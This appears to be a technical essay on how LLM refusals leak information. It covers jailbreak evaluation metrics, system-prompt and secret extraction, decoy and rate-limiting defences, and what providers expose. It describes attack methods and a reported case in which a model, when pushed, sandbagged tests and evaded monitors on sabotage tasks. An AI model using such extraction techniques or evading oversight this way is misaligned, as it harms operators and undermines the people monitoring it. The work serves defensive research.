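The jailbreak tax and the success rate are most informative together. If one attack gets answers to 90 out of 100 questions and 10% of those answers are right, the attacker has nine correct answers. If another attack gets only 20 answers but 90% are right, the attacker has 18. The second attack is twice as useful, although its success rate is less than a quarter as high.

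### What the information view adds

The number of queries doesn't fully describe an attacker's resources, because some replies reveal more bits than others. In the earlier example with one working prompt among 1,024 candidates, an attacker who tests them one at a time has about a 10% chance of success within 100 queries. If each reply instead reveals which half of the remaining candidates contains the working prompt, the attacker needs at most 11 queries. A table listing success rates of 10% and 100% "at 100 queries" would seem to compare two methods, but the difference comes from what the replies reveal.

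Every success rate should come with the disclosure setting, meaning whether the attacker saw only the answer text or also token probabilities, a reasoning trace or refusal labels, and with the query budget, including queries used to develop the attack. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend recording the attacker's access, the number of replies, the stopping rule and any calls to other models.

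To compare attacks at equal information, an evaluator gives each attack the same kind of reply and the same number of queries. In theory, the evaluator could equalize the total number of bits instead, so that 200 queries at 0.1 bits each would match 40 queries at 0.5 bits each. This isn't yet practical, because estimates of how much each reply leaks are unreliable and later replies may repeat what earlier ones revealed.

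A test of an adaptive jailbreak method should include a baseline attacker who repeats the unaltered request as many times as the method queries the model. This attacker learns nothing between tries, so if the adaptive method does no better, the test gives no evidence that the method gains anything from the model's replies.

Evaluators also need to measure what the attacker knew beforehand. An attacker who can already answer 70 of 100 dangerous questions might jailbreak a model on 95 of them and end up able to answer 75. The success rate is 95%, but the attacker gained only five answers. IIL and misuse uplift both measure this gain, though neither measures how much of it the attacker could have gotten from a search engine.

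None of these measures shows how severe the harm would be. If an attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 25% to 90%, the IIL is the same whether the question concerns picking a cheap lock or spreading a disease. Someone who knows the subject has to judge how much damage an answer could do and how hard it would be to act on. Nguyen and colleagues advise reporting severity separately, because a combined score would hide how much each part contributed.

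### What a failed search proves

Recovering a secret proves that a model leaks, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Feng and Stiller (2026) measured this difference in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They trained invented 16-character codes into open Qwen3 models, then trained the models to refuse to reveal the codes. Because they knew each code, they could detect a leak by matching the text, which avoids most of the problems with judges.

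The experiment used 4,096 prompts for each code, made by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user adopts and the form of the request. Every prompt was sent with randomness switched off. In 30 of the 48 combinations of a code and a model, the model leaked the code in response to at least one prompt.

With the full results in hand, they could calculate what a smaller audit would have missed. If $w$ of the $N$ prompts cause a leak, an audit of $B$ prompts chosen at random misses all of them with probability

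$$\binom{N-w}{B} \bigg/ \binom{N}{B}$$

An audit that tries 256 of the 4,096 prompts would miss the leak in 41% of the 30 leaking cases. Most of these misses would come from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts worked. If only one prompt works, an auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Learning from earlier replies helped but didn't solve this problem. Feng and Stiller tested a method that favours prompts resembling those that have already caused a leak. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed the leak entirely in about 43% of cases, because it had no leaking prompt to compare others with until it found the first one.

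If 256 prompts chosen at random from 4,096 cause no leak, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 would. When a model's replies are random, the auditor can calculate a similar limit by repeating one request. After 100 failures, the chance of success per try could still be almost 3%, and at that rate an attacker with a thousand tries would almost certainly succeed.

Testing every prompt on a list removes this uncertainty, but only for those prompts and that way of running the model. In one case, none of the 4,096 prompts caused a leak when Feng and Stiller sent them one at a time, but a separate search with other prompts recovered the code. The same case leaked once when they processed the original prompts in groups of eight, which can slightly alter a model's calculations.

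Feng and Stiller also proved that this imbalance is general. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt again. Certifying that no prompt of limited length causes a leak is co-NP-complete for models in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Some very simple kinds of model allow fast certification, but the proofs don't cover the models companies deploy.

### What a jailbreak evaluation should report

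- What counts as a success, and whether the rate counts replies or requests.
- Which model and settings the evaluators tested, including the temperature and any filters.
- What the attacker could see, and how many queries the attacker used in total.
- Success after 1, 10, 100 and more tries, with results for each request and for unaltered requests repeated as often.
- The judge's precision, recall and false alarm rate for each model and attack, checked against human labels.
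- How accurate the answers were, and how much the attacker gained over what they knew before.
- An expert's assessment of severity, separate from the success rate.
- For a search that found nothing, which prompts it covered, how the evaluators chose them, and what rate of failure the result still allows.

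## How should refusals be designed if they carry information?

The right design depends on what the attacker wants to learn. If the attacker wants a fixed secret, such as a code in the system prompt, the provider can ensure that refusals reveal nothing about it by not using the secret to decide when to refuse. If the attacker wants to know which prompts the model answers, any recognisable refusal shows that a prompt has failed, and the provider can only limit what else the refusal reveals. If the attacker wants dangerous knowledge, refusals matter less than what the attacker can learn by combining the model's answers.

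### A refusal that confirms the secret

Suppose an operator puts a project's code name in a chatbot's system prompt and tells the chatbot never to confirm it. A user suggests names one at a time. The chatbot truthfully answers "no" to each wrong name and declines to comment on the right one, so the user learns as much from the refusal as from a "yes". If 1,024 names were equally likely at the start, the user now has all 10 bits of information needed to identify the name.

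Less consistent behaviour leaks too, only more slowly. Suppose the chatbot declines to comment on the right name 90% of the time and on a wrong name 60% of the time. If the user thinks a certain name is as likely to be right as wrong, one reply about it carries

$$h(0.75) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(0.9) + h(0.6)\right] \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

and the user can ask again.

To stop the leak, the chance of a refusal has to be the same whatever the secret is. Let $R$ be the decision to refuse, $Q$ the question and $T$ the secret. Then

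$$P(R \mid Q, T) = P(R \mid Q) \quad \text{implies} \quad I(R; T \mid Q) = 0$$

and the refusal is worth zero bits. The decision may depend on the question, on a random draw, and on earlier questions and replies, since the user already has those. It may not depend on the secret. The chatbot in the example would follow this rule if it declined to comment on every suggested name, right or wrong. The rule has to cover everything the user can observe, because a longer or slower refusal for the right name would give it away again.

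One natural safeguard, a filter that blocks any reply containing the code name, breaks the rule. It prevents the chatbot from revealing the name directly, but if the chatbot repeats names that users suggest, the filter blocks only the right one and so confirms it. This matters most for short secrets, which people can guess in full.

### Auditing questions to a database

Database researchers faced the same problem. A statistical database gives out totals and averages but is supposed to hide individual records. A program called an auditor screens each question and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a value in someone's record.

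*Query Auditing*, Shmatikov's lecture slides on the 2005 paper "Simulatable Auditing" by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, gives an example in which a denial reveals three people's values. A user asks for the sum of the values and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a denial. The largest value can't be below 5, or the sum would be less than 15. If it were above 5, the auditor would have answered, because the user couldn't tell whose it was. The user can therefore infer that the largest value is exactly 5, which means all three values are 5.

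In another of his examples, each person's value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from narrowing a value down to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values. The user infers that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, because only a sum that low or that high would narrow them that far. The auditor then reveals that the second and third values add up to 50, without accounting for what its refusal gave away. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the user now knows all three values to within one unit: the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

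Kenthapadi (2006) found that earlier researchers had overlooked this, and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. The remedy is a "simulatable" auditor, whose denials anyone could predict from the questions and answers so far. Before consulting the real data, the auditor considers every set of values consistent with its earlier answers, and denies the new question if answering it would reveal too much under any of them.

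This protection also blocks harmless answers. Once the auditor has disclosed a sum of 15, it must always refuse to give the largest value, even though the answer would be harmless for nearly all possible data. A chatbot that follows the same rule will refuse many innocent questions about its instructions.

### Why the rule can't hide a failed prompt

The auditor can keep its denials separate from the data by deciding them without looking at the data. This separation is impossible when someone is looking for a jailbreak, because the pattern of refusals is what they want to learn. If the attacker thinks a prompt has a chance $p$ of working, a recognisable refusal or answer shows whether it worked and carries $h(p)$ bits, even if the model's decision depends only on the question. A model that refused everything would reveal nothing new, but nobody would use it.

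A provider could blur the signal by sometimes refusing prompts that it would normally answer. Suppose an attacker thinks a prompt has an even chance of working, and the provider refuses half of the prompts that would have worked. After a refusal, the prompt still has a one-in-three chance of being one that works, and the reply carries 0.31 bits instead of 1. But the provider also refuses half of its honest users, and the attacker can resend the prompt unless the provider sticks to its first decision.

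### Short refusals and refusals with reasons

A refusal that always uses the same words shows that the prompt failed but hides whether the model or a filter stopped it, which can matter a good deal. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a model before release, an early variant with the biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variants with full safeguards had refused all along, so an outsider couldn't have learned from those refusals that the early model itself rarely refused.

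A refusal that names the broken rule reveals more than a fixed refusal. If a prompt has a 10% chance of success, seeing whether it gets a fixed refusal or an answer provides 0.47 bits on average. If each refusal also names one of eight equally likely rules, the total rises to 3.17 bits. Not all of these bits help an attacker find a working prompt. If the provider publishes its rules, the named rule mainly shows how the model or filter interpreted the request. This can help users identify the offending part, which an honest user can then remove and an attacker can disguise.

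There is little direct evidence on whether giving reasons for a refusal speeds up attacks. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard refusals already help automated attackers, which rewrite their prompts after each failure. If so, leaving out the reasons would remove only part of that help.

### Partial answers

OpenAI has moved away from having its models either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5. The earlier model o3 had learned to refuse when a user's wording suggested bad intent. It gave full electrical specifications for a pyrotechnic firing circuit when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

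Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage of training, each reply earns a reward of

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0$. It earns nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and safe general advice with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. If a user openly states an intention to do harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal.

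Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

| Models | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
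|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the automatic grading, the matched pair differed in safety mainly on dual-use prompts, which could serve an honest or a harmful purpose. The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

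The helpfulness results are less impressive than they look. Safe-completion training raised the matched model's score on malicious prompts by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal a 1 by definition, so a model that correctly refuses these prompts can't score well. The human judgments don't have this problem. The experiments also change reasons, suggested alternatives and partial answers at once, so they can't show what each contributes.

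Partial answers can both hinder and help an attacker. Rewording a request achieves less if replies depend on what the user would receive rather than on how the user asks. But a partial answer shows roughly where the model starts withholding information, which a bare refusal doesn't. An attacker can also combine partial answers, just as they can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers.

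OpenAI has kept the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as the main safety measure and reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on conversations it chose because earlier models had handled them badly. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. This should slow known attackers, but a user whose usual requests suddenly fail may infer that OpenAI has flagged the account.

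### Decoys

A more radical option is to make a failed attack look successful. Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a system that acts only when the model refuses. It passes a short summary of the request to a second model, which writes a reply that looks harmful but contains nothing of use, such as meaningless text in Morse code. Another model judges whether this decoy would pass for a real jailbreak and sends it back for improvement if not. An automated attacker that accepts the decoy stops searching.

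They tried ProAct on six models with four attack methods and four collections of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates with and without ProAct for four of the models and one of the collections, JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% → 0% | 59% → 1% | 45% → 1% | 2% → 0% |
| TAP | 0% → 0% | 74% → 16% | 68% → 9% | 2% → 0% |
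| DAGR | 78% → 14% | 94% → 41% | 88% → 33% | 38% → 6% |
| X-Teaming | 79% → 69% | 99% → 64% | 94% → 28% | 37% → 18% |

The abstract's "up to 94%" reduction is a fall in attack success from 94% to zero for one attack on one model. The average fall ranged from 61 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model to 11 for GPT-5 mini, which had less room to improve. X-Teaming, which works through a whole conversation, often still succeeded. ProAct can't stop a harmful request that the model doesn't refuse. Adding an output filter alongside ProAct on GPT-4.1 mini cut X-Teaming's success to between 0% and 2%, but DAGR still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

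Decoys remove nearly all the information from an apparent success. Suppose 5% of an attacker's prompts work, and the provider replaces 90% of its refusals with decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from real answers. Then only about 5.5% of apparent successes are real. The average reply carries 0.007 bits about whether the prompt worked, compared with 0.286 bits without decoys.

An attacker who can check the content gets those bits back. Anyone can run code to see whether it works, and an expert can recognise nonsense in their own field. Decoys are more likely to fool beginners, who are also the people a real answer would help most. Earlier tests of jailbreak judges found that the judges often mistake useless replies for successes. Decoys exploit this weakness, so a better judge would make them less effective as a defence.

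ProAct's attackers were easy to fool with decoys, so the measured reductions may overstate the effect on an attacker who expects them. Zhao and colleagues kept the attack methods' original settings, which made no allowance for decoys. They also used GPT-4.1 mini for the attacker, the evaluator and related roles, so the judge used to refine the decoys seems to have been the same model as the judge the decoys were meant to fool.

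The other objection is that ProAct can mislead honest users. Zhao and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect them because it acts only after a refusal, but models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and the model refuses all attacks and wrongly refuses 0.5% of other requests. About five in six refusals then go to honest users, who with ProAct would get a fake answer instead. A nurse who gets a plain refusal to a question about overdoses knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a fake answer may not. Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness with IFEval, which barely measures this harm because it tests how well models follow ordinary instructions, and these should rarely provoke refusals.

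### Limiting what the answers add up to

None of these replies limits what someone can learn about a dangerous subject from answers the provider is willing to give. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a defence that would, called information censorship. The provider chooses a number of questions $k$ and a cap $\varepsilon$, and the expected IIL from any $k$ questions must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every attacker the provider considers.

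For a single question, the provider can meet the cap with randomised response, an idea from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model answers with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a reply that gives nothing away, such as an empty one:

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\text{allowed leakage}}{\text{worst-case leakage}},\ 1\right)$$

If the most revealing answer leaks 2 bits and the provider allows 0.1, the model answers 5% of the time. The expected leak is then at most $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ bits. The decision to refuse must not depend on the dangerous answer, or refusals would leak information, as the database auditor's denials did.

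The cap applies to the average, so one attacker in twenty gets the full 2 bits from a single question and the other nineteen get nothing. Attackers can also ask more than once, so the provider has to divide the cap among all their questions. A total of 1 bit over 100 questions allows 0.01 bits each, which cuts the answering rate to 0.5%. Even then, someone who asks the same question 100 times has a 39% chance of getting an answer.

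Sharing the cap equally assumes that leaks simply add up. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leak $L_k$ from $k$ questions satisfies

$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how far the $j$th reply depends on the earlier ones, given what the attacker believes about the dangerous question. These terms vanish if every reply is a fixed function of the dangerous answer, or if the replies are otherwise independent. They can be large when an attacker splits a question into parts.

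For example, suppose the dangerous answer is "yes" if two statements are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise, and each statement is as likely to be true as false. Knowing whether one of them is true doesn't help an attacker guess the answer, so each reply alone leaks zero bits, but the two replies together reveal it. The first term of the bound is zero and the dependence term is 1 bit. A provider that randomly refused only questions that are revealing on their own would answer both questions in full. To prevent this, the provider would have to answer harmless-looking questions at the same low rate.

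The cost to honest users is severe. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, randomised response leaves them with exactly a fraction $t$ of the model's usefulness, or 5% in the first example. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible method of information censorship. Let $W$ be what an honest user wants to know and $X$ the answer to a dangerous question. The user's expected gain $G$ in information satisfies

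$$G \le \varepsilon + H(W \mid X) + I_{\text{permitted}}$$

for every dangerous question and every attacker covered by the cap. The middle term is how much someone who knew the dangerous answer would still have to learn about $W$. The last is how far the reply strengthens an attacker's belief in harmless answers. A historian of epidemics may want a great deal that $X$ doesn't settle, so the limit leaves room for a useful answer. A vaccine researcher who needs the same fact as a weapon-maker can gain little more than the cap allows, unless the reply also points attackers towards a harmless conclusion.

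Glukhov and colleagues offer randomised response as an example of such a defence. To use it, a provider would have to know the worst-case leakage over every possible question and every attacker, which nobody can calculate for a real model.

### A defence that changes during the attack

The discussion so far has assumed that the pattern of refusals stays fixed while the attacker explores it. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built a defence that changes the pattern during the attack. Kaneko and Baldwin also wrote *Bits Leaked per Query*, but the newer paper focuses on experiments rather than on how many bits leak.

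In one defence, a small language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model. In training, the rewriter learns first to recover the plain request from a disguised one, and then to produce rewordings that make the main model answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Training continues after deployment. When the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make refusal of such prompts more likely. Each refusal therefore gives the defence information about what the attacker is trying, as well as showing the attacker that the prompt failed.

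An attack sends many similar prompts in a row, which could push the rewriter much too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each adjustment $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that repeats the direction of recent adjustments and a part $g^{\perp}$ that is new, and apply

$$g' = 0.01\,g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp}$$

so that repetition counts for almost nothing. The rewriter also keeps practising on old examples, to stop it from forgetting how to treat harmless prompts.

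The table shows how often five adaptive attacks succeeded against Llama 3 70B, as judged by Llama Guard. For each attack, the rewriter had trained only on examples from the other attacks. The "best earlier defence" is the most effective of five existing methods that also alter prompts.

| Attack | No defence | Best earlier defence | Rewriter, no updates | Rewriter, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
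| I-GCG | 92% | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 48% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR | 98% | 66% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 58% | 45% | 32% |
| LLMStinger | 99% | 68% | 62% | 36% |

Updating cut the success rates by 29% to 49%. Without damping repeated adjustments, the success rates would have been about 11 percentage points higher. Replies to harmless prompts were at least as close to the reference answers as they were with no defence, though the updates slightly reduced the improvement from the rewriter.

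This result fits the idea that an adaptive attacker depends on a fixed pattern. If a refusal causes the model to refuse similar prompts, what the attacker learned from earlier near-misses goes out of date. But the rewriter kept learning through the whole test set of about 2,000 harmful prompts, so the figures don't show how quickly it would react to one new attacker. It also learns only from refusals, not from successful attacks, and about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

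An attacker might also turn the updates against other users. Prompts that resemble honest requests but are sure to be refused could teach a shared rewriter to block the honest ones too. None of the five attacks works this way. Kaneko and colleagues themselves mention that the method needs extra computation and that new kinds of jailbreak may get through.

### Matching the reply to the unknown

| Reply | What the attacker learns | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
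|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed short refusal | That the prompt failed | No help and no explanation | Reviewers preferred models trained to offer more |
| Refusal with reasons | Also which rule or topic was the problem | Small | No separate test |
| Partial safe answer | Roughly where the limit lies, and facts that may add up | Less detail than they wanted | Safer and more helpful in OpenAI's tests |
| Decoy | Very little, unless they can check the content | False replies after mistaken refusals | Large effect on attackers who didn't expect decoys |
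| Random silence | A limited amount on average | Nearly all answers, under a strict cap | Proof only |
| Updating defence | That the prompt failed, but similar ones may now fail too | Small in tests | Cut success by 29–49% on Llama 3 |

A fixed secret is the easiest case. The chatbot should decline every question about the secret in the same words. It can safely add a reason, such as that it never discusses its instructions, as long as the reason doesn't depend on the secret. Few honest users need to know what is in a system prompt, so these refusals do little harm.

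When an attacker is trying to learn which prompts get through, partial answers seem the best default for dual-use requests, because they help honest users and reduce what an attacker gains by rewording. For requests that the model must refuse outright, a reason taken from published policy gives an attacker less information than one that points to the offending words. An updating defence can be combined with any of these responses. Decoys make sense only where their content is hard to check and the provider has strong separate evidence that the user is an attacker, so that honest users rarely receive them.

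The wording of refusals hardly matters against someone collecting dangerous knowledge, and a provider has to track what each user's answers add up to across sessions. Refusing questions at random is a poor substitute. If a topic is so dangerous that the model can answer only 5% of questions about it, honest users lose only that last 5% when the model refuses them all, and the attacker gets nothing from the model on that topic.

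## What should a provider show, and how many queries should it allow?

How much to show and how many queries to allow depend on what the provider wants to protect. A provider protecting a fixed secret, such as a system prompt, can show more per query if it allows fewer queries, because an attacker can learn at most the bits revealed per query times the number of queries. Against jailbreaks, the number of tries matters more than the number of bits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show most customers the answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. That seems a sensible default, but there is a good case for showing more to customers and researchers whose identity the provider has checked.

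### Bits per query times number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that providers can measure the safety margin that results from how much they reveal and how many queries they allow. According to MBZUAI, a provider that has to reveal more can compensate by limiting queries more strictly and making replies less random.

Suppose a provider allows each account 200 queries a day, and no query can leak more than 0.05 bits about an operator's hidden prompt. An attacker with one account can learn at most $200 \times 0.05 = 10$ bits a day. If the prompt contains 500 bits, recovering all of it takes at least 50 days. With ten accounts, the attacker can pool the replies, which reduces the minimum to 5 days.

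In general, an attacker with $A$ accounts who sends $N$ queries a day from each for $D$ days learns at most

$$A \times N \times D \times I$$

bits, where $I$ is the most that any query can leak. The table gives the minimum for the 500-bit prompt at 200 queries a day per account, with days rounded up.

| Most bits per query | Queries in total | Days, one account | Days, ten accounts | Days, fifty accounts |
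|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 250 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 910 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last row adds 0.5 bits per query, which is Kaneko and Baldwin's estimate of the effect of revealing token probabilities or reasoning traces. That estimate is doubtful, and it concerns whether an attack succeeds rather than the wording of a prompt. If it also held for the wording of a prompt, the provider would have to cut the daily limit from 200 queries to 18 to stay within 10 bits.

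The attacker may not need the whole prompt. If the prompt includes a nine-digit access code, the code makes up only about 30 of the 500 bits, and one account could extract it in three days. An operator who rewrites the prompt every 25 days can keep any one account from collecting more than half of the bits in any version, as long as the old prompt gives no clues to the new one.

### Why the leak per query is hard to cap

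The calculation is easy once the provider knows $I$, but a value as low as 0.05 bits would be very hard to guarantee because it has to hold for every question an attacker could ask, whatever the attacker has already learned. Most of the applications that researchers have tested leaked their whole system prompt, which can fit in a single reply. A query limit therefore can't protect the prompt if the chatbot will repeat it when asked in the right way.

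The cap also has to cover everything the customer sees besides the text. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens a model used for its hidden reasoning, and Anthropic charges for them, so customers can see roughly how long the model reasoned. A count with 30,000 possible values could carry up to $\log_2 30{,}000 \approx 14.9$ bits per reply. The actual leak is probably far smaller, because the length of the reasoning depends mostly on other things, but a provider can't assume it is below 0.05 bits.

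Safeguards can add signals too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers for the GPT-5.6 models that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing and sometimes pause the output for several seconds. A user who notices a pause may infer that something in the reply prompted a closer check.

### Where the budget stops helping

Even under a correct limit on bits, some attackers can recover the prompt early by luck. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing its entire 500-bit prompt and otherwise reveals nothing. The chatbot leaks $500/10{,}000 = 0.05$ bits per query on average, as in the example. Yet an attacker with one account has a 2% chance of getting the whole prompt on the first day, and a 63% chance within 50 days. The 50-day minimum applies only to an attacker who wants to be almost certain of recovering the prompt.

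This matters most for jailbreaks, because an attacker may need only one success. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, learning whether it worked gives the attacker only 0.011 bits on average. Making 200 tries a day then uses about 2.3 bits of a 10-bit budget, but gives the attacker an 18% chance of success on the first day. Anyone who finds a working prompt can also publish it, so others don't need to search.

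A query limit reduces this risk by limiting the number of tries. If each try has at most a $p$ chance of success, the chance of any success in $N$ tries is at most $N \times p$. To keep this bound below 1% a day with 200 queries, the provider needs $p$ to be below one in 20,000. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suit this calculation. Automated attackers adapt over several turns, and for a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI runs these tests without the deployed product's filters, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

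Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can run a copy with no query limit. A provider's query budget then no longer controls how fast outsiders learn about the model's refusals or training data. But an operator's hidden prompt isn't part of the weights. If the operator runs a published model on its own servers, a query limit still slows down anyone trying to learn the prompt, though attackers can practise on their own copies first.

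### What providers show in 2026

The leading closed models have largely stopped returning token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Luna and some other models in the family let developers switch it off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two never return probabilities. Developers also can't change the temperature while reasoning is on, which prevents attackers from using it to make replies more random. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for either restriction.

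Google has reversed its policy on token probabilities. In July 2025, it announced them as a new feature of the Gemini API on Vertex AI. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply, which again gave no reason, was that the change was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. The Chinese edition of its guide to this interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

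All three providers withhold raw reasoning traces and offer at most a summary. OpenAI may require developers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models, "to ensure safe deployment". Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, doesn't explain why the raw trace is unavailable.

Anthropic gives a vague reason for summarizing its models' reasoning, writing that summaries keep the full benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. When the Claude 4 models replaced this with summaries, Anthropic told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. It now recommends leaving out even the summary when an application doesn't show it to users, mainly because the answer then starts to appear sooner.

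All three companies also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which a developer can't read but can send back so that the model can continue where it left off.

Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it can no longer control what users can see, because anyone who runs the model can calculate every token probability and read the whole reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the traces of its commercial models, but it has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and a user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, points out that its full reasoning is available. DeepSeek has also made its model's reasoning visible.

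### The case for showing more

Developers use token probabilities to judge how far to trust an answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes using them to gauge a model's confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. The developer could no longer do this after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked for another method. The complaint is evidence that developers want probabilities, but not that probabilities reliably identify wrong answers.

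In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a product announcement for Google, Dong (2025) argued that showing developers the probability of the chosen token and its main alternatives helps them find faults and build more reliable applications. Google later withdrew this feature from its newer models, but it never said that the feature had failed to help, so the withdrawal doesn't refute the argument.

Reasoning traces also help with debugging. Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to read the summary of the model's reasoning, see how it broke down the task, and use this to correct the answer. If a summary is enough for that, debugging is a weak reason to release the raw trace.

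A better argument for showing more is that withholding a signal to stop attackers also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the provider. The studies that found private details in reasoning traces depended on models whose traces the researchers could read. For closed models, outsiders can study only summaries and answers, and have to rely on the provider for everything else. Finlayson and colleagues made a similar point about token probabilities, which can expose an unannounced change of model.

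### The case for showing less

In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attacks took fewer queries when the attacker saw token probabilities or traces. This is the most direct evidence against disclosure, though it is uncertain how much of the reduction came from the extra information. Kaneko and Baldwin don't conclude that providers should hide everything, and Kaneko told MBZUAI he plans to propose ways to balance transparency against the risk.

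The evidence is stronger when the secret is a piece of text. Reasoning traces often repeat confidential details that the answers leave out, and some models do this in half of their replies. A summary can't leak more than the trace it replaces, as long as the summarising model sees nothing else that depends on the secret. But it may still include the secret itself, as when summaries of Gemini's reasoning included a password.

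Providers also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. A full trace gives the imitating model much more to learn from than an answer alone. OpenAI cites distillation as a reason for some of its restrictions on encrypted reasoning. It removes the reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches to a less capable model, another model family or another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so when someone edits earlier parts of the conversation. Distillation is a commercial concern as well as a security one, so an outsider can't tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than the company.

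### Monitoring what users can't see

A provider can hide traces from users and still read them. OpenAI monitors the complete record of what Astra models do inside the company, including their reasoning, and staff who receive an alert can stop the work. It runs a similar system on all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Hiding traces may make them more useful for monitoring, because a provider that publishes traces has a reason to train the model to make them presentable.

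Monitoring hidden traces has become less dependable, however. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Outsiders know about the decline only because OpenAI reported it, and they can't repeat the tests without the raw traces.

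### Counting queries across accounts

In the example, fifty accounts reduced the minimum time from 50 days to one, so a limit on each account works only if accounts are hard to get. A provider has to work out which accounts belong together, because a single budget shared by all users would allow too little leakage per reply. If a service answered a million queries a day and had to keep the total leak to 10 bits, each reply could leak only 0.00001 bits.

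The problem is harder when customers reach the model through another company's application, because thousands of people may share one API account. OpenAI asks these companies to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stays the same for each end user without revealing who they are. This system depends on the company cooperating, and a person who signs up to the application twice may get two codes.

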